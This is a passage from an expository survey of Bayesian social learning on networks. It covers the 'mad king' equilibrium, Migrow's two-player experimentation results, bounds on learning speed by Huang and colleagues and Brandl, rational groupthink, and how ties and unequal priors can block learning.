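Now suppose the theorem were false. Then there would be larger and larger networks on which the probability that everyone learned was below 95%. None of these networks could include a person with 231 contacts, so they would all have the same cap of 230. The argument for finite egalitarian networks would therefore apply, and it shows that the probability can't stay below 95%.

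The imitation principle also holds for patient agents, but a patient agent's first choice might not reveal her signal. If Omar's contacts all chose 0 in period 0 regardless of their signals, he would learn nothing from those choices, even if he had a million contacts.

### The mad king

In a network that Mossel and colleagues call the mad king, people have a reason to hide their signals in this way. All watching is mutual, so L is 1. The king watches n ordinary people, a court of R_C members and a regent. The regent also watches a bureaucracy of R_B members. The ordinary people and the court watch only the king, and the bureaucracy watches only the regent. The court and the bureaucracy have fixed sizes, and the bureaucracy is much larger than the court. The number of ordinary people can grow without limit, so no fixed d bounds the number of people the king watches.

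In the equilibrium that they construct, play goes as follows, except in rare cases where the bureaucracy's first choices leave the regent unsure:

| Period | Bureaucracy | Regent | Court | King | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | follow their signals | follows his signal | follow their signals | follows his signal | choose 0 |
| 1 | weigh their signals and the regent's first choice | pools the bureaucracy's first choices | weigh their signals and the king's first choice | pools the court's first choices | choose 0 |
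| 2 | copy the regent | repeats his choice | copy the king's period 1 choice | copies the regent's period 1 choice | copy the king's period 1 choice |
| 3 onwards | copy the regent | repeats his choice | copy the king | repeats his choice | copy the king |

The people choose 0 twice because the king threatens them. If any of them chooses 1 in period 0 or period 1, the king will choose 1 in every later period, whatever he knows. They would then learn nothing from his choices, and they have no other source of information. The people can't see each other, so the others would not know that he was punishing somebody. They would assume his 1s reflected the regent's opinion and copy them.

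The king needs both the court and the bureaucracy to keep the people from following their signals in period 1. If the people did follow their signals, he would see a huge number of independent choices by period 2 and act on them, and everybody would learn. From period 2 on, the people's choices no longer depend on their signals, because they have seen the king's period 1 choice, which pools the court's signals and outweighs anything a single person knows.

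The people stay quiet in period 0 so that they can see that choice. This reason no longer applies in period 1, when the king is already making the choice. They stay quiet then to learn the regent's opinion, which draws on the much larger bureaucracy and reaches them through the king one period later.

### What silence costs and what it buys

A signal that favours 0 is stronger than one that favours 1. A signal that favours 1 has a log-likelihood ratio just above 1, which makes its recipient 73% sure that S = 1. A signal that favours 0 has a ratio just above −√7, or about −2.65, which makes its recipient 93% sure that S = 0. About 95% of people therefore receive a signal for 1 if S = 1, and about 35% do if S = 0.

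Nora, one of the people, has a signal that favours 1, and she saw the king choose 1 in period 0, so she is 88% sure that 1 is right. If she chooses 0 in period 1, as the king demands, her chance of being right in that period is 12% instead of 88%.

Suppose the court has eight members. If Nora defies the king in period 1, she still sees his choice from that period, which pools ten signals (the court's, the regent's and his own). After that she learns nothing more, so she has about a 0.7% chance of being wrong in each later period. If she obeys, she knows the regent's opinion from period 3 on and is almost never wrong. She gives up 0.76 of one period's payoff to gain about 0.007 in every period from then on. Obeying is better for her if λ is above about 0.991.

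Defying the king in period 0 would be much worse for Nora, because she would never learn more than her own signal and the king's. People with a signal for 0 have no reason to defy him in that period, because he demands the action they already prefer.

With a court of 18 instead of eight, the king's period 1 choice misleads Nora only about 0.02% of the time. She then has less to gain from the regent's opinion, and obeys only if λ is above about 0.9997. The error shrinks exponentially as the court grows, so the people have to be correspondingly more patient. This explains the first half of the ordering that Mossel and colleagues require:

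e^(R_C) ≪ 1/(1 − λ) ≪ R_B,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The quantity 1/(1 − λ) is roughly the number of periods that matter to an agent. It is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

The second half of the ordering concerns everybody except the people. The king, the regent, the court and the bureaucracy are as patient as Nora, but the equilibrium requires them to follow their own opinions at the start. They do so because, whatever they choose, they will soon know the regent's period 1 choice (or, in the regent's case, what the bureaucracy chose). Experimenting could help them only if the regent's choice is wrong, which is rare and becomes exponentially rarer as the bureaucracy grows. A bureaucracy much smaller than 1/(1 − λ) would seem to be enough for this purpose, so the ordering is probably stricter than necessary.

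### Why the signals are lopsided

If signals were symmetric, near 1 and −1, first choices would often cancel out. Suppose a bureaucrat chose 1 in period 0 and saw the regent choose 0. Her log-likelihood ratio would be almost zero, and her next choice would depend on tiny differences in the strength of her signal. The regent would then learn something new from the bureaucracy in period 2 and might change his mind.

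With the lopsided signals, a bureaucrat's log-likelihood ratio in period 1 is about 2 if she and the regent both chose 1 at first, about −1.65 if their first choices differed, and about −5.3 if both first choices were 0. So she chooses 1 in period 1 only if both first choices were 1. The regent saw both first choices, so he can predict what she will do and learns nothing from it.

The square root keeps the king from being undecided in period 1. By then he has seen k choices in favour of 1 and m in favour of 0, counting his own, and his log-likelihood ratio is close to k − √7 m. Because √7 is irrational, k − √7 m can't be zero for any positive whole numbers k and m. With ten signals, he is closest to undecided with seven 1s and three 0s, when he is still 72% sure that 0 is right. He therefore always loses something by acting against his opinion. If the strengths were 1 and −2, he could be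 almost exactly undecided, and a patient king might then prefer to experiment.

### How often the people end up wrong

The people's first two choices are always 0, and from period 2 on they copy the king. Their choices never depend on their own signals, so the outcome depends only on the signals of the king, the regent, the court and the bureaucracy. If S = 0 but the bureaucracy's first choices strongly favour 1, the regent chooses 1 for ever and everyone ends up copying him. Mossel and colleagues show that the probability of this is at least e^(−cR_B) for some constant c that does not depend on n. This bound is the same however many people there are, so the probability that everyone learns cannot approach 1 as their number grows.

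This probability is extremely small, however. Even with only 1,000 bureaucrats, the regent's pooled evidence misleads him with probability below 10⁻¹²⁶. The example therefore proves that the theorem needs some limit besides L when agents are patient, but it does not show a patient society doing badly.

On the same network, myopic agents learn from everybody. The people follow their signals in period 0, so a king with a million subjects is almost certain of the state in period 1. The people, the court and the regent copy him in period 2, and the bureaucracy copies the regent in period 3.

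Moderately patient agents also learn on this network. Every signal makes its recipient at least 73% sure. If λ is below about 0.70, the bound from the first section implies that somebody this sure never acts against her opinion, so in every equilibrium everyone follows her signal in period 0. The king then sees n independent choices, and the argument about Omar applies. Mossel and colleagues remark that strategic agents may therefore learn less effectively than myopic ones.

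### Would the king carry out his threat?

The king never has to carry out his threat, because nobody defies him. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's plan only has to be a best reply to the others' plans, so an agent loses nothing by making a threat that is never tested, however much it would hurt them to carry it out.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a stricter standard. As *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* defines it, people's beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule and correct expectations about others' strategies, and their choices must be optimal given those beliefs at every point where they might have to choose. The choices must be optimal even at points that the equilibrium never reaches, such as the one where the king has just seen Nora choose 1.

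Mossel and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the mad king's equilibrium meets this standard. They thought it probably does not, because the king would have no incentive to punish anyone. Nobody seems to have published an answer since.

A rough calculation supports their suspicion. Suppose Nora chooses 1 in period 0. News of this takes two periods to affect the regent, so his period 1 choice is as reliable as it would otherwise be. If that choice is 0, the king is almost certain in period 2 that 0 is right, but his threat obliges him to choose 1. With λ = 0.995, he loses about 0.005 of his total payoff in that period alone. The most he could gain is from removing his remaining doubt, which with 100 bureaucrats is typically less than one in a billion, so no reaction from anyone else could make the punishment worthwhile for him.

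Nora's choice of 1 would not change the king's mind about the state, because in period 0 she had only her own signal to go on. Even if he concludes that her signal favoured 1, this multiplies the odds of S = 1 by only about 2.7, which is too little to sway a king who is almost certain of the opposite.

The king's threat can work only if the definition lets him believe anything after an event he thought impossible, including that Nora's choice proves S = 1. The definition in *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* (2026) does not restrict such beliefs, and does not need to, because every relevant situation in that trading game occurs with positive probability. In the mad king's network, Nora's defiance has probability zero, so whether the threat works depends on how the definition restricts beliefs. Under any reasonable restriction, Nora can expect the king to follow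 his own interest, so she has no reason to hide her signal.

This does not affect the theorem for egalitarian networks, which covers every Nash equilibrium and therefore every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Nor does it affect the royal family, where everybody does what she thinks best and nobody threatens anyone. But if we accept only credible threats, we no longer have an example in which patience stops a large network with mutual watching from learning. Building one along the same lines seems hard, because the king can hide an opinion only by acting against it. He loses most by doing so when he is sure, which is also when his opinion is most useful to the people.

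### Two patient people with equally good signals

Nora acts against her opinion because of what the king would do otherwise. A person might also do so without any threat, to see how others react. Migrow worked out when a player benefits from this in the two-player game that Eva and Finn played earlier.

His first theorem is that when signals are symmetric, following one's current opinion is an equilibrium for any degree of patience, even if one player is more patient than the other.

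Eva's signal is 1.2 and Finn's is −1.0, and in period 1 their cut-offs are 0.84 and −0.84. Eva's estimate of x is 0.14, so she should choose +1, but she is not at all sure. Suppose she chooses −1 instead, to see what Finn does. If Finn's signal were above −0.84, he would choose +1 in the same period. Eva would then know that the two signals add up to more than zero and that +1 is right, but she would have learned the same by choosing +1 herself.

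In fact Finn chooses −1, so Eva learns that his signal is below −0.84. Again she would have learned this anyway. But Finn now believes that her signal is below 0.84, so he is certain that the sum is negative. He settles on −1, and she learns nothing more from his choices. If she had chosen +1, they would have gone on disagreeing, and she would have kept learning about his signal.

Eva could try to restart the exchange by switching to +1 in period 2. By Finn's reasoning, this should be impossible, so the result depends on how he reacts to something impossible. Migrow considers two rules:

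- Finn treats the switch as a slip and ignores it. He stays with −1, and Eva learns nothing.
- Finn takes the switch seriously and discards what he concluded from her earlier −1. Eva is then back where she would have been without the deviation, but one period later, and she has also paid for a choice that she thought was wrong.

Eva gains nothing under either rule, and because the gain is zero rather than merely small, making her more patient does not help.

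The game could still have other equilibria in which patient players behave differently, but Migrow rules out some of them. Suppose both players shifted their cut-offs away from the myopic ones but kept them mirror images of each other. A player whose signal is exactly at the shifted cut-off would learn everything that matters to her from the other's next choice, whatever she chose herself. So she would have no reason to choose the action that looks worse, and neither would players with signals close to hers. Migrow also rules out symmetric strategies with two cut-offs in the same period, in which a player takes one action for middling signals and the other for both high and low ones. It is not known whether more complicated strategies could form an equilibrium.

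### Two patient people with unequal signals

Migrow's second theorem shows that following one's current opinion is never an equilibrium in endless games without this symmetry. The asymmetry can be as simple as one player having better information than the other.

Suppose that the error in Finn's signal has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. For someone who knew both signals, the right action would then depend on the sign of Eva's signal plus a quarter of Finn's. If Eva chooses +1 in period 0 and Finn chooses −1, the period 1 cut-offs are about 0.41 for Eva and −3.43 for Finn. Finn needs a very negative signal to choose −1 again, because Eva's signal is so much more reliable.

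Unlike the cut-offs in the symmetric game, these don't cancel, since 0.41 − 3.43/4 is about −0.45. Both players can therefore choose +1 in period 1 even though their pooled signals favour −1. Suppose Eva's signal is 0.41, just above her cut-off, and Finn's is −2.0. The pooled evidence is 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09, so −1 is the better choice. But if both follow their opinions, they choose +1 in period 1 and never change.

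If Eva chooses −1 in period 1 instead, play continues like this:

| Period | Both follow their opinions (Eva, Finn) | Eva deviates in period 1 (Eva, Finn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 2 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| 3 onwards | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |

Finn takes Eva's −1 to mean that her signal is between 0 and 0.41. Her signal therefore persuades him less, and he goes back to −1 in period 2, as he would with any signal of his own below about −0.80. Eva, who has gone back to her own opinion and chosen +1, concludes from his choice that his signal is more negative than she had thought. In period 3 she switches to −1, and both stay there. Nothing Eva does after period 1 surprises Finn, so the result does not depend on how he would react to a choice he had thought impossible.

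Deviating to −1 in period 1 lowers Eva's expected payoff in that period by only about 0.004, because at a signal of 0.41 she is almost undecided. It raises her expected payoff by about 0.03 in period 3 and about 0.05 in every later period. With λ = 0.5, the gain is more than four times the loss. For a smaller λ, we can take a signal even closer to the cut-off. The loss then shrinks towards zero but the gain does not, so for every λ above zero she should deviate at some signals.

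In general, a player has to wait several periods for the useful information, and the wait is longer the more alike the two players are. This is why the theorem requires a game that never ends. If the players are similar enough and the game stops after a fixed number of periods, it may end before a player can gain from deviating, and following one's opinion is an equilibrium again.

### From two people to a network

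Migrow's symmetric result depends on each of two people seeing everything the other has seen, so that agreement leaves neither anything to learn. It does not imply that patient people on a larger network would follow their opinions. In an endless row, Ann and her neighbour may agree in period 1, but she can still learn from him about the person on his other side, so she may have a reason to care how he reacts to her.

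His asymmetric result suggests that on most networks somebody will sometimes have a reason to experiment, because people in different positions know different things. But it does not imply that experiments are harmful. Eva's deviation led both players to the better action, whereas following their opinions had locked them into the worse one. The theorem shows only that following one's opinion is not an equilibrium, not what patient players with unequal signals would do instead.

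No experiment or threat can prevent learning on large egalitarian networks, because Mossel and colleagues' theorem covers every equilibrium. But the required network size n may depend on λ, so a more patient population might need a larger network.

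## If new information keeps arriving, how fast do people learn?

In the models so far, each agent receives only one signal, at the start. In Huang and colleagues' model, every agent receives a new private signal in every period, just before she chooses. The state still never changes, and agents still see only their neighbours' past actions. For the parents, the new signal could be a chat with a different nurse every day.

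If people keep receiving new signals, everyone in a finite network eventually learns the state. Even someone who watched nobody would learn it, because an endless series of independent signals reveals the state. A royal family could not mislead the public forever, since Mona's own signals would eventually outweigh the royals' first choices. The remaining questions are how long learning takes and whether a large network learns faster than a small one.

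### Measuring speed

An agent's speed of learning is the rate r at which her probability of error shrinks, so that in late periods this probability is roughly e^(−rt). Formally, it is the limit of

−(1/t) log P(Aₜ ≠ S)

as t grows (or the lower limit, if this quantity keeps fluctuating).

Suppose that signals are right 90% of the time and that Paula, who watches nobody, goes with the majority of her signals. After t periods, she can be wrong only if at least half of her signals were wrong. Each sequence with exactly half of its signals wrong has probability (0.9 × 0.1)^(t/2) = 0.3ᵗ, and there are roughly 2ᵗ such sequences, ignoring a factor that doesn't affect the exponential rate. Her probability of error is therefore about 0.6ᵗ, and her speed is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. In the long run, her probability of error falls by about 40% each period.

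If n people see each other's signals, each has n × t signals after t periods, as many as Paula has after n × t periods. They therefore learn n times as fast as she does. Ten people who pool their signals learn at a speed of about 5.1, and 1,000 people at about 511.

### A limit that no network can exceed

People who see only choices cannot learn nearly this fast. Let M be twice the largest absolute log-likelihood ratio of any single signal. Huang and colleagues prove that the speed of learning is at most M in every equilibrium, on strongly connected networks of any finite size, and for every discount factor below 1. The result also holds with more than two states or actions, and when people see each other's choices only in some periods.

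A signal that is right 90% of the time has a log-likelihood ratio of log 9 ≈ 2.2, so M is about 4.4. A thousand people who watch their neighbours' choices therefore learn more slowly than ten people who pool their signals. The thousand people lose at least 99% of the information in their signals, no matter who watches whom.

But the speed describes only the long run. If 1,000 people all watch each other and are myopic, each sees a thousand independent choices in the first period, and the majority of these is wrong with probability below 10⁻²²¹. Ten people who pool their signals need about a hundred periods to become that reliable. The theorem implies that the ten eventually become more reliable than the thousand, but not how soon. People on a long row, where everyone watches two people, don't get this early advantage.

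### Why very fast learning is impossible

The proof supposes that people learn faster than M and derives a contradiction. It starts from the imitation principle, which needs an adjustment for forward-looking agents, because they may deliberately choose the worse action today. Suppose Ann watches Ben. From tonight on, she could repeat for ever whatever he did last night, and her expected loss would then be his probability of error last night. Her equilibrium strategy can't do worse than that. Tonight's choice alone accounts for a share 1 − λ of her payoff, so

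P(Ann is wrong in period t) ≤ 1/(1 − λ) × P(Ben is wrong in period t − 1).

With λ = 0.9, Ann is at most ten times as likely to be wrong as Ben was the night before. This factor of ten doesn't grow with t, so it doesn't affect the exponential rate. For example, if Ben's chance of error shrinks by a factor of e each period, ten times his current chance equals his chance 2.3 periods earlier. Ann therefore learns at least as fast as Ben, and on a strongly connected network everyone learns at the same speed.

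Here too, agents stop experimenting once they are confident enough. The confidence threshold in this model is c/(c + 1 − λ), where c depends only on the payoffs. For the payoffs used here, c is 2, so the threshold is about 95% when λ = 0.9. Each agent's signals eventually make her almost certain, so from some period on everyone is above the threshold and patient agents act like myopic ones.

The next step is to split Ann's log-likelihood ratio into two parts. The social part is the ratio an outsider would calculate from all the choices Ann has seen, including her own, without seeing her signals. The private part is what her signals add.

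The private part is at most M × t in size. A hundred 90% signals can add up to at most 220 in either direction. The outsider has already inferred something about Ann's signals from her choices, and correcting that inference can take up to another 220, which is why M includes a factor of two.

The social evidence grows at least as fast as people learn. If Ann's probability of error at time t is about e^(−rt), an outsider who sees only her latest choice can infer the state with almost the same probability of error, so the social evidence is at least about r × t.

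Suppose, then, that people learned at speed 5. By period 100 the social evidence would be about 500 in favour of the truth, and the private evidence at most 440, so nobody's own signals could change her choice. From some period on, everyone's choices would depend only on earlier choices, and new signals would have no effect. Information from old signals might still be spreading through the network, but the social evidence would eventually stop growing. This contradicts the assumed speed, which requires the social evidence to grow by 5 in every period.

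Huang and colleagues point to a similar effect that Xavier Vives found in a 1993 model of firms learning from market prices. As prices become more informative, firms rely less on their own information, so new information enters prices more slowly.

### Networks with one-way links

The bound applies to everybody only because all agents learn at the same speed. If one person at the centre watches n − 1 others who watch nobody, her learning speed grows in proportion to n, while each of the others learns at Paula's speed. She can learn this fast because nobody watches her, so the others don't neglect their own signals to copy her.

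Somebody in every finite network learns slowly, though, because the network contains a strongly connected group (possibly a single person) whose members watch nobody outside it, and the theorem applies to that group. Huang and colleagues also consider an endless row in which each person watches only the one ahead. Information never flows from the people behind to those ahead, yet everybody's speed is at most M. People further back learn at least as fast as those ahead of them, so if one person were faster than M, everybody behind her would be too. They would all eventually ignore their own signals, leaving only the signals of the finitely many people in front.

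### The first ten periods

The theorem concerns only late periods, so Huang and colleagues also calculated exact error probabilities for the first ten periods. They assumed myopic agents with yes-or-no signals, arranged in a row where each person watches both neighbours.

In period t, a person's choice can depend on t² signals. By period 10 that is 100 signals, with about 10³⁰ possible combinations, too many for a computer to go through one by one. The calculation instead treats the two sides of a person separately. This works because, given the state and her own choices, what happens on her left is independent of what happens on her right. It doesn't work on a grid, where information can also travel round in loops.

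The probability of error fell roughly exponentially almost from the start. For signals that are right 60% to 90% of the time, people did worse in all ten periods than a group of five who pooled their signals. Such a group has 50 signals by period 10, so a person on the row does worse with choices that could reflect 100 signals than she would if she saw 50 signals directly.

Nobody has a comparable calculation for patient people, who may spend the early periods experimenting.

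### Groupthink without a wish to conform

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) shows what a group that learns slowly looks like, which the later proof by contradiction does not. For myopic agents who all watch each other, it calculates the probability that everyone has chosen the wrong action in every period so far.

Suppose that Paula now belongs to a group of nine, that S = 1, and that by bad luck all nine start by choosing 0. As signals arrive, most people's own evidence soon favours 1, but Paula has to weigh hers against the fact that the other eight are still choosing 0. Everybody has seen the same choices, so in each period anyone whose private log-likelihood ratio exceeds a common threshold switches to 1. Paula therefore learns from the others' choices only that none of them has crossed the threshold yet. Given the state, their signals are independent, so these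 eight pieces of evidence add up.

The threshold Paula uses depends on the threshold everyone else uses, and the two must match. If the others' threshold were very high, few of them would cross it even if S = 1, so their conformity would be weak evidence for 0 and Paula would need only modest evidence to switch. If it were very low, their conformity would be strong evidence for 0, and she would need much more. Harel and colleagues show that the threshold grows in proportion to time and that exactly one slope balances these two effects.

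For normally distributed signals, the slope is a fraction

(√n − 1)/(√n + 1)

of the rate at which an average person's own evidence grows. For nine people this is one half. Suppose that signals have mean 1 or −1, depending on the state, and variance 4. Each signal then adds 0.5 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. After 400 periods an average person's own signals amount to about 200, and the threshold is roughly 100. Somebody whose own signals amount to 90 has odds of e⁹⁰ to one that 1 is right, and she still chooses 0 because the other eight do. She is not making a mistake in her reasoning, and she has no wish to fit in.

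More generally, if a wrong consensus has lasted long enough, every member's own signals almost certainly favour the right action strongly. In a queue herd, by contrast, each person has only one signal, and some of those signals favour the wrong action. Paula, on her own, chooses the wrong action only when her signals favour it.

A wrong consensus that lasts 400 periods is extremely rare, but it is far more likely than 400 periods of pooled signals that mislead all nine. Its probability falls at a rate of

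4n/(√n + 1)²

times the speed of one person alone. The group's errors can't become rarer than this event, so the formula is an upper limit on the speed of learning. For nine people it is 2.25 times Paula's speed, for 100 people 3.3 times and for 10,000 people 3.9 times. It never reaches 4. In the long run, four people who share normally distributed signals therefore do better than any number of people who watch each other's choices.

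Adding people makes each person more reluctant to dissent, because there are more conforming neighbours to outweigh, but it also adds potential dissenters. These two effects nearly cancel. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of eight who watched each other's choices did no better than groups of four.

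Harel and colleagues also study what happens in early periods when each person's signal gets weaker as the group grows. They weaken the signals so that the first round of choices doesn't reveal the correct answer. Whatever the group's size, its signals in one period are together as informative as a single normal signal with mean 1 or −1 and variance 1. For any fixed t, everyone in a very large group will then almost certainly repeat the majority choice from period 1 in periods 2 to t.

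That majority is right about 79% of the time. By period 9, the pooled signals would be right 99.9% of the time, but the group is still right only 79% of the time. With 10,000 people, the log-likelihood ratio is typically about 0.02 for one person's signal in one period and above 1 for the majority's choice. It typically takes hundreds of periods before even one of the 10,000 has enough evidence of her own to dissent.

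### Could a planner do better?

People in these models choose what is best for themselves and do not care whether their choices inform anyone else. It would be natural to blame the slow learning on this. Florian Brandl shows in *The Social Learning Barrier* that it is not the main reason. Even if a planner could prescribe everyone's behaviour in advance, on any network and for any number of people, at least one person would learn no faster than a fixed limit. The limit is the average evidence that a single signal provides in favour of the truth. For signals that are right with probability p, it is

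(2p − 1) log [p/(1 − p)].

The theorem has to be about the slowest person because a planner can easily make some people learn fast. Suppose half of 1,000 people always choose whatever their newest signal favours, and the other half watch them. If each signal is right 90% of the time, the watchers learn at a speed of about 255, but the people they watch go on being wrong 10% of the time for ever.

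The planner needs people's choices to be right almost always, but also to depend on their signals often enough for others to learn from them. Suppose everyone has settled on 0. If S = 0, errors can become rare quickly only if people hardly ever leave 0, whatever signals they receive. But the signals that would make Ann leave can occur in either state, and t of them can be only a limited number of times likelier if S = 1 than if S = 0 (at most 9ᵗ times, for 90% signals). So if her probability of leaving falls fast enough when S = 0, it is also tiny when S = 1. The sum of these probabilities over all people and all later periods can then stay below 1, which leaves some chance that S = 1 and nobody ever leaves 0, so that the group never learns.

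This simple version of the argument gives the limit M again. Brandl improves on it by replacing the most extreme signals with typical ones. Ann will almost never receive 100 right signals out of 100. A typical series has 90 right and 10 wrong, which gives net evidence of 80 × log 9 ≈ 176, or 1.76 per period. The table shows how much this lowers the limit, and also gives each limit as a multiple of the speed at which one person learns alone.

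| Signals are right | Speed of one person alone | Limit M | Limit from average evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.020 | 0.81 (40 times) | 0.081 (4.0 times) |
| 75% of the time | 0.144 | 2.20 (15 times) | 0.549 (3.8 times) |
| 90% of the time | 0.511 | 4.39 (8.6 times) | 1.76 (3.4 times) |

The improvement is greatest for weak signals. With any of these signals, four people who pool what they know learn faster than the slowest member of any network, whatever plan the members follow.

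The new limit also holds if people's signals in the same period are correlated. It assumes nothing about why people choose as they do, so it covers people who reason badly or follow rules of thumb. In equilibrium on a strongly connected network, everyone learns at the same speed, so the limit applies to all of them.

### A plan that comes close

Huang and colleagues had noted that nobody knew how a planner could make a group learn faster than one person alone, even if everyone observed everyone else. Brandl gives a plan that does this. With enough people, the group's learning speed gets arbitrarily close to the limit.

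Each person follows her own signals if they are nearly as one-sided as they typically would be, and otherwise copies the most popular choice of the previous period. If each signal is correct with probability 90%, the planner might tell people to trust their own signals when at least 85% of those signals agree. In period 100, Paula would then follow misleading signals only if at least 85 of her 100 signals were wrong, which has probability below 10⁻⁶⁸. If she simply went by the majority of her own signals, she would be wrong with probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

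In about 4% of cases Paula's signals are not one-sided enough, and she copies the majority. Most people in any late period do have one-sided signals, so they choose independently, and a large majority of them choose correctly. In a group of 1,000, the most popular choice is even less likely to be wrong than Paula's signals are when they are one-sided. The speed under this plan is about 1.55, three times that of one person alone. Raising the requirement from 85% towards 90% brings the speed closer to 1.76, but fewer people then have signals that are one-sided enough, so the plan needs a larger group.

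On other strongly connected networks, people can't see the most popular choice directly. After each "vote", the plan therefore has everyone repeat earlier choices in a fixed order for n(n − 2) periods, until they all know how everyone voted. That takes 80 periods after each vote for ten people, and nearly a million for 1,000 people. The delay doesn't lower the speed, because it is the same after every vote and the speed describes only the very long run.

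The plan is not an equilibrium, because anyone could learn faster by always copying the most popular choice, which is more reliable than her own signals. If everyone did that, the choices would no longer contain any new information.

The conflict between being right and being informative disappears if each state has two equally good actions. Suppose the direction a baby's head was turned made no difference to safety. Parents could then choose back or stomach according to their best guess, and use the direction of the head to show their newest signal. If signals were yes-or-no, each choice would reveal the newest signal without being any less safe, and people would learn as fast as if all signals were public. This behaviour is an equilibrium if everybody watches everybody.

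### Seeing the neighbours' signals too

Brandl also lets people see their neighbours' signals. If everyone watched everyone, all information would be public. On a sparse network, the equilibrium speed is at most the earlier limit times the number of people in the largest neighbourhood, including the person at its centre. For 90% signals on a row, the new limit is 3 × 1.76 ≈ 5.3, about ten times the speed of one person alone, whether the row has a hundred people or a million.

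The proof treats everything Ann sees in one period as a single large signal. If Ann and Ben are neighbours, each of their large signals includes both of their individual signals, so the large signals are correlated. Combining signals this way works only because the theorem allows correlation between people's signals.

### What nobody knows about equilibrium

These are all upper limits. Anyone can ignore her neighbours and go by her own signals, so in equilibrium people learn at least as fast as they would alone. With 90% signals, the equilibrium speed on a strongly connected network is therefore between 0.51, the speed of learning alone, and 1.76. No one knows whether any equilibrium on any network is faster than 0.51. Huang and colleagues could not settle this even for two myopic people who watch each other.

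Brandl suggests that a mediator might help by letting people see more of others' choices as a reward for departing from a consensus. This would give people a reason to act on their own signals. It is also unknown whether this would speed up learning.

Incentives do turn out to be the obstacle in a related problem, where people choose in sequence, once each, and each has one signal. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) ask whether a planner can keep the expected number of wrong choices finite. They study signals that can be arbitrarily strong, so everybody chooses correctly from some point on. The expected number of wrong choices can still be infinite, because runs of wrong choices occasionally last a very long time. This happens, for example, if private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

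A planner could solve the problem by dictating everyone's decision rule, but not by only controlling what each person learns about earlier choices. People with precise information about others' choices hardly use their own signals, and people with vague information make too many mistakes. Subsidies for going against the majority can help, but only if the planner offers substantial ones to infinitely many people. Few people need to collect them, and Brandl and colleagues show that the expected cost can be as small as the planner likes.

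## Which assumptions does the result depend on?

When each person receives only one signal, no later evidence arrives to correct a mistake. The theorem for egalitarian networks therefore assumes, in addition to its condition on the network's shape, that signals never tie, that both states start out equally likely, that people have exactly two actions, and that they all know the network and move at the same time.

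### Ties

In the appendix to their paper on myopic agents, Mossel and colleagues show how ties can prevent learning. People stand in a row, and each watches the people on either side. Each receives a yes-or-no hint that is right with probability 2/3, and anyone who finds both answers equally likely follows her own hint.

A hint for 1 doubles the odds of S = 1 and a hint for 0 halves them, so people only need to count hints. Suppose S = 0 and four people next to each other, Quinn, Rosa, Sam and Tess, have the hints 1, 1, 0 and 0. In period 0 they all follow their hints. In period 1 Rosa knows of two hints for 1 (her own and Quinn's) and one for 0 (Sam's), so she stays with 1. Sam knows of two hints for 0 and one for 1, so he stays with 0. In period 2 Rosa can work out that Tess's hint was 0, because Sam would have switched to 1 if Tess had started with 1. Rosa now counts two hints for each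 state, so she follows her own hint and chooses 1 again. Sam chooses 0 for the same reason.

Rosa learns nothing more from Quinn or Sam, because both stay with their first choices whatever the people beyond them do. In general, anyone who has the same hint as at least one neighbour keeps the same action for ever, so no information passes beyond the first two neighbours who share a hint. If the hints beyond Rosa alternate for a while, she gradually learns more of them, but the hints she knows about never favour switching.

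In a long row, about 19% of people have a wrong hint and at least one neighbour with the same wrong hint, so they stay wrong for ever. The chance that a row of 100 people contains no such pair of neighbours is about 1 in 11,000. The probability that everyone learns therefore goes to 0 as the row grows. Mossel and colleagues conjecture that no other way of breaking ties, even a random one, would lead to learning.

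If hints varied even slightly in strength, two hints on each side would almost never balance exactly. The agreement theorem implies that Rosa or Sam would then eventually switch to the other's action, and everyone in a long enough row would almost certainly end up choosing correctly, although the row might have to be very long. The example also relies on myopia. If Rosa cared about later periods, she would lose nothing by trying action 0 while undecided, to see how Sam reacted.

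Ties matter much less when people see more of each other's choices. In *Social Learning Equilibria*, Mossel and colleagues prove that when everyone in a group knows everyone's final choice, they can disagree only if their pooled signals leave the probability of S = 1 at exactly one half. With 100 signals that are each right two times in three, such a tie occurs in about one in 4,500 cases.

### Unequal starting odds

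The theorem assumes that S = 0 and S = 1 are equally likely at the start. If S = 1 instead has probability 0.8, signals that would give private beliefs between 0.3 and 0.7 with equally likely states give beliefs between 0.63 and 0.90, so everyone thinks 1 is the better action, whatever her signal. If everyone is myopic, they all choose 1 in period 0, learn nothing from each other and choose 1 forever. With probability 0.2, S = 0 and every choice is wrong, however large the network is.

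Mossel and colleagues point out that this happens on every network and in every equilibrium if people discount the future enough. By the bound from the first section, λ below about 0.56 is low enough here. Patience does not remove the problem. If everyone else chooses 1 whatever they see, nobody learns anything from an experiment, so "always choose 1" is an equilibrium for every λ.

Mossel and colleagues prove the theorem only for equal starting odds, to limit technicalities. They say it would be enough for the private belief to have a positive probability of being above one half and a positive probability of being below it. With the same signals, this holds if the starting probability of S = 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

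The grid shows why the condition helps. Suppose S = 1 has an initial probability of 0.65. Someone who always chooses 1 is right 65% of the time. Someone who follows her private belief chooses 0 only if her signal is unusually strong, and she is right 65.6% of the time. The gain is small, but Gina is right at least 65.6% of the time in the long run, so she can't nearly always choose 1 in both states. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

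### People who watch too few others

The theorem also requires a strongly connected network. Otherwise, a finite group may watch nobody outside it, so its members can learn only from each other. For example, five people with signals that are right 60% of the time will be right only about 68% of the time if they go by a majority vote, even if millions of others watch them.

Strong connection is not necessary, since people in the endless one-way row learn without it. Each person must be linked by chains of observation to infinitely many others, but the royal family example shows that this alone is not enough.

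### More than two actions

Suppose people could choose any number a between 0 and 1, and lost (a − S)² in each period. Someone who assigns probability p to S = 1 expects to lose p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², which is smallest at a = p, so her choice reveals exactly what she believes.

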